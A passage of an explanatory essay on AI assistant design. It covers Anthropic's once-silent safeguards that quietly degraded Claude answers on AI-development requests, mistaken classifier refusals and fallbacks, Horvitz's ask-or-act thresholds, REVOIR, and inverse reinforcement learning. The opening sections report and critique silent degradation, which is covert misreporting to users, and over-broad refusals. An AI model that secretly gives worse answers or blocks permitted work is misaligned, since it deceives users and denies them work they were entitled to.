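Critics objected to different things. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wished that Anthropic had dropped the whole category of refusals. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the company was entitled to its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, however frustrating they were, and that the restriction on model development was the damaging part. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi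 Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic could refuse to help people build frontier models and objected only to its doing so silently.

### Was there a good case for silence?

A hostile user can learn from a notice which attempts the classifier has caught, and can use that to try to get around the safeguard. They will learn much less from an answer that is somewhat worse but comes without a notice. Withholding notice therefore has a real advantage, but only for settings meant to restrict people.

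In its own explanation, which Willison quotes, Anthropic put more weight on speed. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could have a narrower target, so the company could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The reasoning seems to be that if attackers can find the edge of a restricted area, the classifier also has to cover a margin around it, which contains a lot of ordinary work.

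*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises the question of why Anthropic used visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could do more immediate harm, if silent ones were harder to defeat. Anthropic may have had more time to make those safeguards robust. In that case, silence allowed it to release the model before the fourth safeguard was ready, and the argument for silence would weaken as the classifier improved.

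Commenters on the same essay disagreed about whether a silent safeguard would fool the people it was aimed at. One argued that a well-resourced state would work out which answers were degraded, while ordinary users would not. Another replied that someone who had never seen Fable 5 do its best work on a task might find the difference hard to recognise. Neither had evidence from the safeguard itself, which was silent for a few days at most.

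One argument against silent safeguards is that users can't report false positives they don't know about, so the company has less reason to fix them. When a safeguard is visible, people whose harmless requests trigger it can complain, and the company can use their complaints to improve the classifier. The essay credits this process with much of Anthropic's earlier progress in reducing unnecessary refusals. The restricted area could also grow without anyone outside the company noticing. Anthropic may have been right that its silent safeguard had very few false positives, but nobody else could have checked.

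Silence also affected many more people than the 0.03% figure suggests. Several of the essay writer's friends worked on AI safety, often on research close to model development. Almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

Their doubts were reasonable. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that the safeguard affects a particular request. Suppose also that a degraded answer is disappointing 80% of the time and an ordinary answer 20% of the time. After a disappointing answer, the probability that the safeguard was responsible is

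$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 17\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend much on them. Even if the safeguard never changes this researcher's answers, they can't rule it out as the cause of a bad one. They may redo the work by hand or switch to another company's model. If users were reliably notified whenever the safeguard acted, the probability that it caused a bad answer would be zero when no notice appeared. Visible safeguards therefore also help people whose answers they never change.

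The case for silence is therefore weaker when more honest users work near the restricted area. AI research has many such users, and the border between frontier development and the rest of the field is blurry. Silence might be easier to defend for a narrow kind of request that almost nobody makes for a legitimate reason. Even then, Anthropic could disclose that the restriction exists, as it did in the system card, though users would still have to trust its account of the scope.

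### False positives after the change

When Anthropic made the safeguard visible by giving users notices, it warned that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The revised system card says the company had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

One commenter on the silent-safeguards essay soon experienced a mistaken fallback. He had asked Fable 5 to analyse and try to fix possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint, and the system moved him to Opus 4.8. He said the work was so good that he wouldn't have noticed the switch if the system hadn't told him. His experience supports the argument for notices and suggests that a mistaken fallback sometimes does very little harm.

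Other commenters had trouble with the filters that were visible from the start. One asked about building a tool to classify software bugs and got a cybersecurity notice. In a new chat, after an explanation of what had happened, Fable 5 helped. Another had asked how results on a psychological test looked after controlling for IQ, and could only guess that the system had mistaken psychometrics for biology. These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to write, so they don't give an error rate. But the user with the software question could try again because a notice had appeared.

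Lambert's essay also quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Up to one session in twenty therefore had at least one fallback, whether correct or mistaken.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, by September frontier LLM development had become one of the three categories with the lowest false positive rates, along with biology and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic doesn't give the rates there, so the classifier could be good or merely better than the one for cybersecurity. Anthropic also calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and says it still wants fewer false positives. It asks for user reports, which may have helped, but hasn't published how much they contributed to the improvement.

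### What users see now

Anthropic and OpenAI now both tell users when a safety check interferes with a request, but they leave different decisions to the user. The table compares Anthropic's apps with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The Codex details come from OpenAI's help page on safety checks and apply to GPT-5.6.

| | Claude apps | Codex with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What appears | A notice of the switch, and a label naming the model that answered | A message that the request needs additional safety checks and may take longer |
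| Who decides to use a weaker model | The system, unless the user has turned switching off | The user, who can choose to retry with a faster, weaker model |
| What happens otherwise | The conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model | The answer continues after the check, or the user sees "This content can't be shown" |
| How to object | "Send feedback" | A thumbs-down or a message to OpenAI's support staff |

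Anthropic's switch, "Switch models when a message is flagged", is on by default. When it is off, Fable 5 still won't answer a flagged request, but no other model answers until the user agrees. Turning it off would have prevented the engineer's mistake about which model did her calculation.

OpenAI makes the same choice the default. It promises on its page that the retry control in Codex will not silently switch models. The promise covers only that control, and ChatGPT has kept some automatic switching for safety. OpenAI planned to bring the new messages to ChatGPT with GPT-5.6.

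The notices explain what happened better than they explain why. Text the user never typed can trigger Anthropic's classifiers, so a person who sees a notice may not know what caused it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is working on using "account trust signals" to reduce mistakes. That could spare many honest users, but two people might then send the same words and get different models, and neither would learn from the notice that their account was the reason.

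OpenAI already acts on an account's history. If someone sends many requests that look risky, additional checks may run for a while on everything they ask, including questions unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. An older message told these users that their conversations had multiple flags for a possible risk. The newer one says only that "this request" needs checking, so a user might look for a problem in an ordinary question. Feedback doesn't immediately remove the checks, and they have no fixed end date.

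In software that other companies build on Claude, the notice of a refusal or fallback goes to the developer's program, and the customer sees it only if the developer has chosen to display it. Both companies also offer special access for approved researchers and security professionals. This helps people who know in advance that their work will trigger the checks, but it does little for someone with a single question about IQ.

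### Notices people ignore and settings they leave alone

The formula for the loss from a wrong autocorrection also shows how much a notice can help. Suppose a mistaken change of model wastes 30 minutes of the user's time if they don't notice it and 2 minutes if they do. If 10% of users would notice without help, the average loss is 27.2 minutes. If a notice raises that to 60%, the loss falls to 13.2 minutes. In this invented example, the notice is well worth having, but nearly all the remaining loss falls on the 40% of users who still don't notice the change.

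More notices wouldn't necessarily bring that 40% down. If an assistant reported every change in its reasoning effort, its memory and its tone, people would probably stop reading the reports, including the occasional one that mattered. Shneiderman's idea of adaptation below the table suggests leaving out changes that don't affect what users can expect. But the company that makes the changes usually judges which ones those are.

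Settings have a similar problem. Findlater and McGrenere cite a study by Wendy Mackay of Unix users, who customised very little because it took time, was difficult or didn't interest them. In the menu experiment, three people changed nothing despite clear instructions, arrow buttons and a chance to win $10. A chat assistant is harder to configure than a menu because a setting's effect may not appear until weeks later, in an answer the user can't compare with another.

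Maes made a similar objection in 1997, when she said that designers couldn't just keep adding sliders and buttons. She thought some people choosing a film would rather be "couch-potatoes" and wait for a suggestion. If such people had the right to set everything themselves, they would mostly keep the defaults, which someone else chose without knowing anything about them.

Because most participants in their study liked one of the two personalised menus best, Findlater and McGrenere proposed a compromise in which the system would occasionally suggest an item to add or remove and the user would decide. Users would control every change without having to arrange a menu from scratch. But each suggestion would interrupt their work, so the system would need a way to determine when one was worth making.

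## The view that systems should ask when a question is worth its cost

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) in response to the debate between Maes and Shneiderman. He thought designers could combine automation with direct control. In his view, whether a system should act on a guess, ask about it or do nothing depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how good or bad each outcome would be for the user.

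### Four outcomes and a threshold

Suppose a chat assistant suspects that a user wants shorter answers from now on. It can shorten them or keep them the same length, and she may or may not want the change, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz's method gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | She wants shorter answers ($G$) | She doesn't ($\neg G$) |
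|---|---|---|
| The assistant shortens them ($A$) | 1 | 0 |
| The assistant does nothing ($\neg A$) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Let $p$ be the probability, given the evidence, that she wants the change. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

With these numbers, shortening the answers is worth $p$ and doing nothing is worth $0.8 - 0.4p$. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives the threshold that Horvitz calls $p^*$:

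$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)]} = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx 0.57.$$

The assistant should shorten its answers if it is more than 57% sure that the user wants shorter ones. That threshold is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), the same formula used for a classifier's threshold. The 0.8 is what she loses by getting a change she didn't want (a false positive), and the 0.6 is what she loses by not getting one she did want (a false negative).

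The utilities can change from one minute to the next, and the threshold changes with them. In Horvitz's examples, a program opens a calendar window unasked. The threshold rises when the person is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted window then does more harm. It is lower on a large screen, where the window covers less of the person's work, and when the person is in a hurry and loses more if the help doesn't come.

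### Asking as a third choice

The assistant could also ask her. Suppose her answer always leads to the right setting, but the time and attention the question takes lower the value of the best outcome by 0.1 for either kind of user. Asking is then worth 0.9 if she wants shorter answers and 0.7 if she doesn't.

The expected utility of asking is $0.9p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 + 0.2p$. This equals the expected utility of doing nothing at $p = 0.1/0.6 \approx 0.17$ and that of acting at $p = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875$. The assistant should therefore do nothing below 17%, ask between 17% and 87.5%, and act above 87.5%. The 57% threshold no longer matters, because asking is better than acting or doing nothing at that probability.

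All this assumes that an unwanted change does fairly little harm because the user notices it and switches it back. Suppose instead that the assistant saves the preference in its memory without telling her, and leaves out details she needed for weeks. If that outcome is worth −2, acting is worth $3p - 2$, and the upper threshold rises to $2.7/2.8 \approx 0.96$. (Horvitz uses a scale from 0 to 1, but only the relative sizes of the differences affect the thresholds, so a negative number does no harm.)

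| | Do nothing below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't ask | 57% | – | 57% |
| A question costs 0.1 | 17% | 17% and 87.5% | 87.5% |
| A question costs 0.3 | 50% | 50% and 62.5% | 62.5% |
| A question costs 0.1, and an unwanted change is silent and lasting | 17% | 17% and 96% | 96% |

An assistant that is 90% sure what a user wants should go ahead if she will see the change, but ask if she won't. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about mistakes that are hard to reverse. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely, but the email is harder to undo. So a system can't decide whether to ask from the probability of error alone, even if its estimate is perfectly calibrated.

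A real assistant has more than three choices, such as shortening one answer as a trial or offering a button. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help unprompted, extends Horvitz's reasoning to any number of options. If everything else stays fixed, the expected utility of each option is a straight line in $p$, and the best choice can change only where two lines cross. But other factors often vary. A 60% chance that someone wants help may justify showing a good draft but not a poor one, so an assistant that relies only on the probability will sometimes choose badly.

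### LookOut

Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft's email and calendar software, Outlook. When someone opened a message, a classifier estimated from its text how likely the reader was to want the calendar or a new appointment. If the estimate was below the lower threshold, LookOut did nothing. If it was between the thresholds, LookOut asked the user. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and accepted answers such as "sure" or "go away". If the estimate was above the upper threshold, LookOut created a draft appointment, which the user could correct before saving.

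LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or just set the two thresholds. Someone who hated interruptions could narrow the range in which LookOut asked questions without giving up its help. A cautious user could judge its guesses before relying on them by keeping it in manual mode and having it display a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted.

Much of the design was meant to limit the trouble a wrong guess caused. If a message didn't name a clear day, LookOut opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the user to find the day. Unanswered questions disappeared by themselves, but stayed longer when the user was more likely to want the service. LookOut also delayed its offers. Horvitz had recorded how long people read a message before they called up the scheduling tools, and found that the time increased with the message's length, up to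 a point.

Microsoft showed LookOut in a national television commercial in 1998, according to Microsoft's page on *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz didn't report how often its guesses were right or whether it saved people time, so LookOut is better evidence that engineers can build a system on this rule than that such a system helps users. Scheduling was also an easy case, because the user saw every draft appointment and could decline to save it.

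A system that decides to do nothing can reconsider later, as LookOut did each time the user opened another message. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz wrote that such assistants may often face "inescapable uncertainties" about people's goals, and that they should keep weighing whether to act, wait or pause to find out more. Waiting is an easy way to learn what the user wants when the next message will probably make it clear.

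### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to be once a question has been answered. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b),$$

where $b$ is what the system believes now, $V(b)$ is the expected utility of the best choice under that belief, $y$ is a possible answer to question $q$, and $b_y$ is the belief after hearing it. The system should ask if this value exceeds the cost of the question.

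If the assistant in the original example is 60% sure that the user wants shorter answers, its best choice without asking is to shorten them, which is worth 0.6 on average. If it asks, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 40% chance of one worth 0.8, for an average of 0.92. The user's reply is therefore worth 0.32. Asking has a cost of 0.1, so it is better than acting without asking by 0.22.

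Many systems use a simpler rule and ask until their uncertainty has fallen far enough. This can lead to useless questions, because an answer may reduce uncertainty without changing the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet factory whose records contain outdated prices for glucose syrup and maltose. With today's maltose price, updating the syrup price lowers the highest profit the factory can expect from 3,250 dollars to 2,800. The most profitable recipe stays the same, so a planner gains nothing by asking about the syrup price. The maltose price does change the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

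A question can also be very valuable when a system is already fairly sure. In the example with the silent, lasting change, the assistant is most uncertain at 50%, but doing nothing is reasonably safe at that point, and a question improves the expected outcome by only 0.20. At 82%, the risky change and doing nothing look about equally good, and a question improves it by 0.39. An assistant that asked only when it was unsure would miss the case where asking helps most.

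A question's value can also depend on what information the system already has. Tang, Fan and colleagues describe a task in which a planner schedules rides for passengers in two vehicles. A rule that no ride may exceed 25 minutes makes no difference to the best plan if the planner has only the official records, but it matters a good deal once the planner has learned the day's other changes. A system that values each question separately would have no reason to ask about the rule at the start.

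Dong and colleagues tested whether language models could use the formula. In one experiment, a model played two versions of a guessing game, one worth 1 point for identifying an animal and the other worth 10 for diagnosing a patient's disease. When each question took away 0.05 points in both versions, the model asked about the disease for several rounds longer than a rival that stopped at a fixed level of confidence. This seems right, because a wrong diagnosis lost ten times as many points as a wrong animal, while the deduction for each question was the same.

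The formula matched or beat the best of the simpler rules in 18 of 20 conditions, even though those rules had been tuned for each condition. It failed when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and a penalty of 0.20 per question, the formula scored −0.96, while the best policy, never asking, scored 0. If the model's estimates had been accurate, the answers would have helped enough on average to offset the penalty, so the model probably overestimated how much they would help.

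### How REVOIR decides

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to open-ended conversation, where nobody can list every possible goal in advance. Its method, REVOIR, also takes into account that users may correct a wrong answer.

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. They could mean the 1947 film with Edmund Gwenn, the 1994 remake with Richard Attenborough, or one of several television versions. REVOIR first has a language model propose five things the user might mean. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For simplicity, suppose only two meanings get any weight, 0.7 for the 1947 film and 0.3 for the remake.

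REVOIR then drafts the answer it would give now and has the model grade it against each meaning. An answer that names only Gwenn scores 1 if the user meant the 1947 film and 0 if they meant the remake, so its expected score is 0.7.

Next, the model drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the reply that a user with each meaning would give, such as "the 1994 one". REVOIR then updates the weights, drafts a new answer and grades it. If asking which version the user means always leads to the right answer, the expected score after asking is 1. Subtracting the cost of 0.1 leaves 0.9, which is more than 0.7, so REVOIR asks.

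The result can change if the user is able to correct a wrong answer. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, here 0.3. If a correction also costs 0.1 and leads to a perfect answer, answering at once is worth

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.97.$$

That beats 0.9, so REVOIR names Gwenn and waits to see whether the user objects. Most users then never have to answer a question. For the same reason, autocorrect doesn't ask before changing "teh".

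REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could miss something like the limit on ride times, which is worth asking about only after another question has been answered.

### REVOIR's results

The first experiment used ambiguous factual questions like the one about Santa. A language model played the user, and another graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. "Information gain" is a version of REVOIR designed to reduce uncertainty rather than improve the answer. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to reason before each step, without explicitly calculating whether to ask.

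| | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions, if the user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.569 |
| Information gain | 8.2 | 0.529 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.556 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

This comparison gives REVOIR and the information-gain version the same limits on free words (300 for the user to read and 150 to write). When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions. Even counting corrections, it interrupted the user less often. Its answers were no worse, so asking added little when correcting a mistake was easy.

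When the first answer was final, REVOIR asked more questions than ReAct, but its answers scored only about 0.01 higher. When users could correct answers, the two scored almost the same, and REVOIR needed fewer exchanges. There wasn't much room for improvement, though, since a model that already had the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did unexpectedly well without asking questions. With some reasoning switched on, it often listed every likely meaning, so its answer about Santa named Gwenn, Attenborough and the actors in three television versions. These answers scored higher than REVOIR's, though the grading favoured them by not penalising length or details about the wrong film. Even so, a list that takes five seconds to read may well be better than a question. An assistant has less scope to cover every meaning when it changes a setting, since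 it can't both remember a preference and forget it.

In the second experiment, an assistant prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of people whose profiles it had as examples and 56% of those of new people. A policy that other researchers had trained to ask questions on this task satisfied 44%. REVOIR had no training on the task and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Without example profiles, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that asked at every opportunity, and asked an eleventh as many questions.

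These are large savings, but even the best version got more than 40% of preferences wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. Those methods could ask questions while cooking, whereas REVOIR had to ask all of its questions before it started, so the comparison may understate how well REVOIR performs.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also gave ordinary reasoning models more time to think. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked very few questions at reasoning settings above low, and its answers didn't steadily improve. Other small models showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that the models spent the extra effort on improving their answers rather than on checking whether they had understood the question. If larger models do the same, a router that sends a hard, ambiguous request to a slower model could get a more elaborate answer to the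 wrong question.

### What the rule takes for granted

The thresholds are reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. Horvitz trained LookOut's first classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of which concerned scheduling. If only a tenth of someone's email concerns scheduling, a message that such a classifier scores at 90% has about a 50% chance of being about scheduling, unless the designer corrects for the different base rate. With the thresholds from the worked example, LookOut would then have acted when it should have asked. Horvitz doesn't mention such a correction, though LookOut also learned from each user's own email, which should have helped. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases, where the stakes were ten times as high.

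Nobody knows exactly what a question costs, either. If the cost rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the worked example, the range in which the assistant should ask shrinks from about 71 percentage points to 12.5. At costs above about 0.34, it should never ask. *Deciding whether to ask clarifying questions in large scale spoken language understanding* warns that a voice assistant that asks about every ambiguity it detects can overwhelm people with redundant questions, and that designers find it hard to set good thresholds by hand. A formula based on costs doesn't remove that difficulty, because someone still has to choose the costs.

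Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, but acknowledge that real mental effort is more complicated. A fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first. REVOIR's first experiment had no penalty for words within the user's limits, so a short question could be penalty-free, and its kitchen experiment used a penalty of 0.0005 per question. Both experiments therefore show that REVOIR can avoid useless questions, but they are much weaker evidence that it can tell when a useful question isn't worth the interruption. The right penalty also differs between people. Most users of ChatGPT's health feature chose not to have it ask each time, but a penalty that suits them would be too high for someone who wants to approve every use.

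REVOIR's strategy of answering first depends on users noticing mistakes. The simulated user always read the answer and knew what it should have been about. People who ask about a film can probably tell when the answer is about the wrong one, but they can't object to a false preference that an assistant has stored without their knowledge.

People who do notice a mistake may not explain what is wrong. Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people play the part of someone who knows about last-minute changes that a planning system doesn't know about. The experimenters told participants when a plan was wrong, but 43% of the participants' replies to wrong plans still left out the fact that would have fixed the plan, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Simulated corrections are therefore likely to be more useful than real ones, so methods that rely on corrections may look better in simulation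 than in practice.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did check some of this. Nine people read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied the user. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. In another test, the simulated user gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time, and REVOIR kept most of its advantage. But these replies were unhelpful rather than false, so they left REVOIR no worse informed. No one has yet run the experiment with real users that would settle the matter.

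A system should ask for permission even when it is nearly certain of the answer. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a user would let it send her medical records to a clinic. Horvitz's rule could easily favour sending them without asking. Tang, Cao and colleagues argue that permission should be a fixed condition, so that no expected benefit can make up for its absence. In their model, the system keeps a record of what the user has actually authorised, and only a verified act of consent can change it, so a confident guess that she would agree is not enough. This seems a sensible limit on Horvitz's rule for settings that expose private data or commit the user to something.

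### When the user has a reason to lie

The rule also depends on users answering honestly, which a designer can usually count on when a setting serves the user. REVOIR assumes this by modeling the interaction as an assistance game, in which the assistant and the user share a goal that only the user knows. The assumption of a shared goal fails for a teenager who wants the adult version of ChatGPT, because the system is designed to keep teenagers out of it.

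Suppose there is a 30% chance that an account belongs to someone under 18, and the system asks the user's age. All adults tell the truth, but 80% of minors claim to be adults. After the user claims to be an adult, the probability that they are a minor is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7} \approx 26\%.$$

With the earlier 10% threshold for restricting an account, the system would restrict this one at 30%, at 26%, and if the user admitted to being a minor. No answer could change the decision, so asking would only waste the user's time.

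OpenAI relies on a selfie check to restore full access to adults whom its age prediction wrongly restricted. The check is much like a question, but it demands more of the user and gives a more reliable answer. ChatGPT applies the restrictions before it has that answer, so the adult has to correct the mistake afterward. Adults can also verify their age in advance if the option appears in their settings, and OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account.

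Intent is harder to verify than age. If an assistant asks people why they want to grow a pathogen, someone planning an attack can claim to be making a vaccine. Anthropic and OpenAI get around this by checking who researchers are before giving them special access. An identity check can confirm that a virologist works at a vaccine laboratory, but not what she will do with the answer.

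## The view that behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants

Horvitz's thresholds apply to the probability that a user wants something, which systems usually estimate from behaviour, such as which answers someone keeps, which suggestions they accept and when they give up. According to the fourth view, this probability can't be estimated from behaviour alone, because people who want very different things can behave the same way. A system also has to make assumptions about how people choose, and more data won't necessarily show that an assumption is wrong.

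### Many goals, one set of choices

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns to behave in ways that earn a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour. One of them gives every action the same score, so anything the person does counts as optimal.

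Plausible explanations of the same behaviour can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a student who uses a Spanish app keeps choosing hard exercises. She may enjoy a challenge, or she may dislike hard exercises but want to pass an exam in June.

| Her goal | Enjoyment | Help with the exam | Total before the exam | Total after the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A challenge | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| A pass | −1 | +3 | +2 | −1 |

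Before the exam, both goals give her equally strong reason to choose hard exercises, so even her lapses into easy ones would be equally frequent under either. If the app concludes that she loves difficulty, it will keep giving her hard exercises in July, when she may want a rest.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out how much of a person's goal is left undetermined by their behaviour. For example, if an app has 10 screens with four buttons on each, a goal consists of 40 scores, one for each button on each screen. The user's behaviour supplies only three independent numbers per screen, because the frequencies with which they press the four buttons must add up to 100%. That makes 30 numbers, so 10 remain undetermined however much behaviour the app records.

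They also proved that a machine can infer a person's goal, apart from an added constant, if it observes her pursuing that goal in two sufficiently different environments. For the Spanish student, July might be different enough. But the proof assumes that the machine already has an accurate model of how the person chooses, including how often she picks something other than the best option.

### A goal and a way of choosing

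Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and many combinations of $p$ and $R$ give the same $\pi$.

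In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and believe, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to enjoy a big win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will get one. Either goal would lead her to call, even though the two are opposites.

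The same problem arises with a woman who watches videos until one in the morning and is tired at work.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| More sleep | She often gives in to impulse |
| Exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks the best action |
| Nothing | She follows habits that no goal affects |
| The opposite of everything she does | She always picks the worst action |

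Observing her in July wouldn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all four explanations can still fit her behaviour.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, gives little reason to reject the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every combination of goal and planner that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations are barely more complex than this minimum. A programmer can build one by taking the description of what the woman does and adding a line that scores 1 for doing it and 0 for anything else.

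Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. A programmer can reverse the goal in any explanation by putting a minus sign in front of it and another in front of the planner. The two signs cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

The sensible explanation, that she wants more sleep but gives in to impulse, probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong her impulses are, when she gives in to them, and which of her actions count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but they prove their results about the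 absurd explanations and the reversed goal, which hold for any computer language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

People nevertheless guess one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. If Alice were real, we could probably find out what she wanted by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but we would be assuming that she acts to get what she wants.

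Asking a person what she wants doesn't avoid the problem completely, because her answer is also behaviour. To learn from it, a system has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so. That is often safer than assuming that they choose what is best for them. A person who stays up too late may have no trouble telling an app that she would like to go to bed earlier.

The theorem therefore shows that systems need assumptions, but it doesn't show that their guesses are usually wrong. How good an inferred setting is depends on how accurate the assumptions are and how much harm an error in them does.

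### When an assumption is false

A common assumption is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. If $r(c)$ is the value of option $c$ to the person and $C$ is the set of options they are choosing from, the probability that they pick $c$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, the person nearly always picks the best option, and when it is zero, they pick at random.

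The formula requires the system to know $C$. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts sits nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

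A chat assistant could make this mistake with its own menu of quick and careful modes. Suppose half of all users prefer each mode, and a user who knows about both picks the one they prefer 90% of the time. If such a user stays in quick mode for one session, the assistant should be 90% sure that they prefer it. After two independent choices it should be about 99% sure, and after three, 99.9%. But if the user has never opened the menu, staying in quick mode is no evidence that they prefer it, and the estimate should remain at 50%. An assistant that assumes this user knows about both modes will wrongly become more confident with each session.

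Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind with simulated people and robots on small grid maps. They divided the errors into five types. The median loss was zero in each type, because the robot's best route was usually the same despite the error, but a few cases were much worse. The largest losses came when the person's actual options and the options the robot thought the person had each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's set. In the most extreme case, the robot concluded the opposite of the truth about what the person wanted.

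A system can detect some of these errors. If a person picks something the robot had ruled out as impossible, the robot's list of options must be wrong, and it can return to a safe default. In the menu example, the system gets no such warning, because a user who preferred the quick mode would also stay in it.

A system can also misunderstand the kind of mistakes people make. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared simulated robots that knew about a person's bias with robots that assumed noisy rationality. The biases did far more damage when the robot made the wrong assumption than when it knew about them. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward without noticing another further away. A robot that assumed the person was far-sighted misjudged how much they valued the two rewards.

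Assuming that people never make mistakes is riskier still. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an inference method that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error in that assumption, whereas one that assumes their choices are noisy tolerates many kinds of error.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a slightly wrong model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to a huge error in the inferred goal. To prove this, they construct an artificial person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the machine happened to record, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

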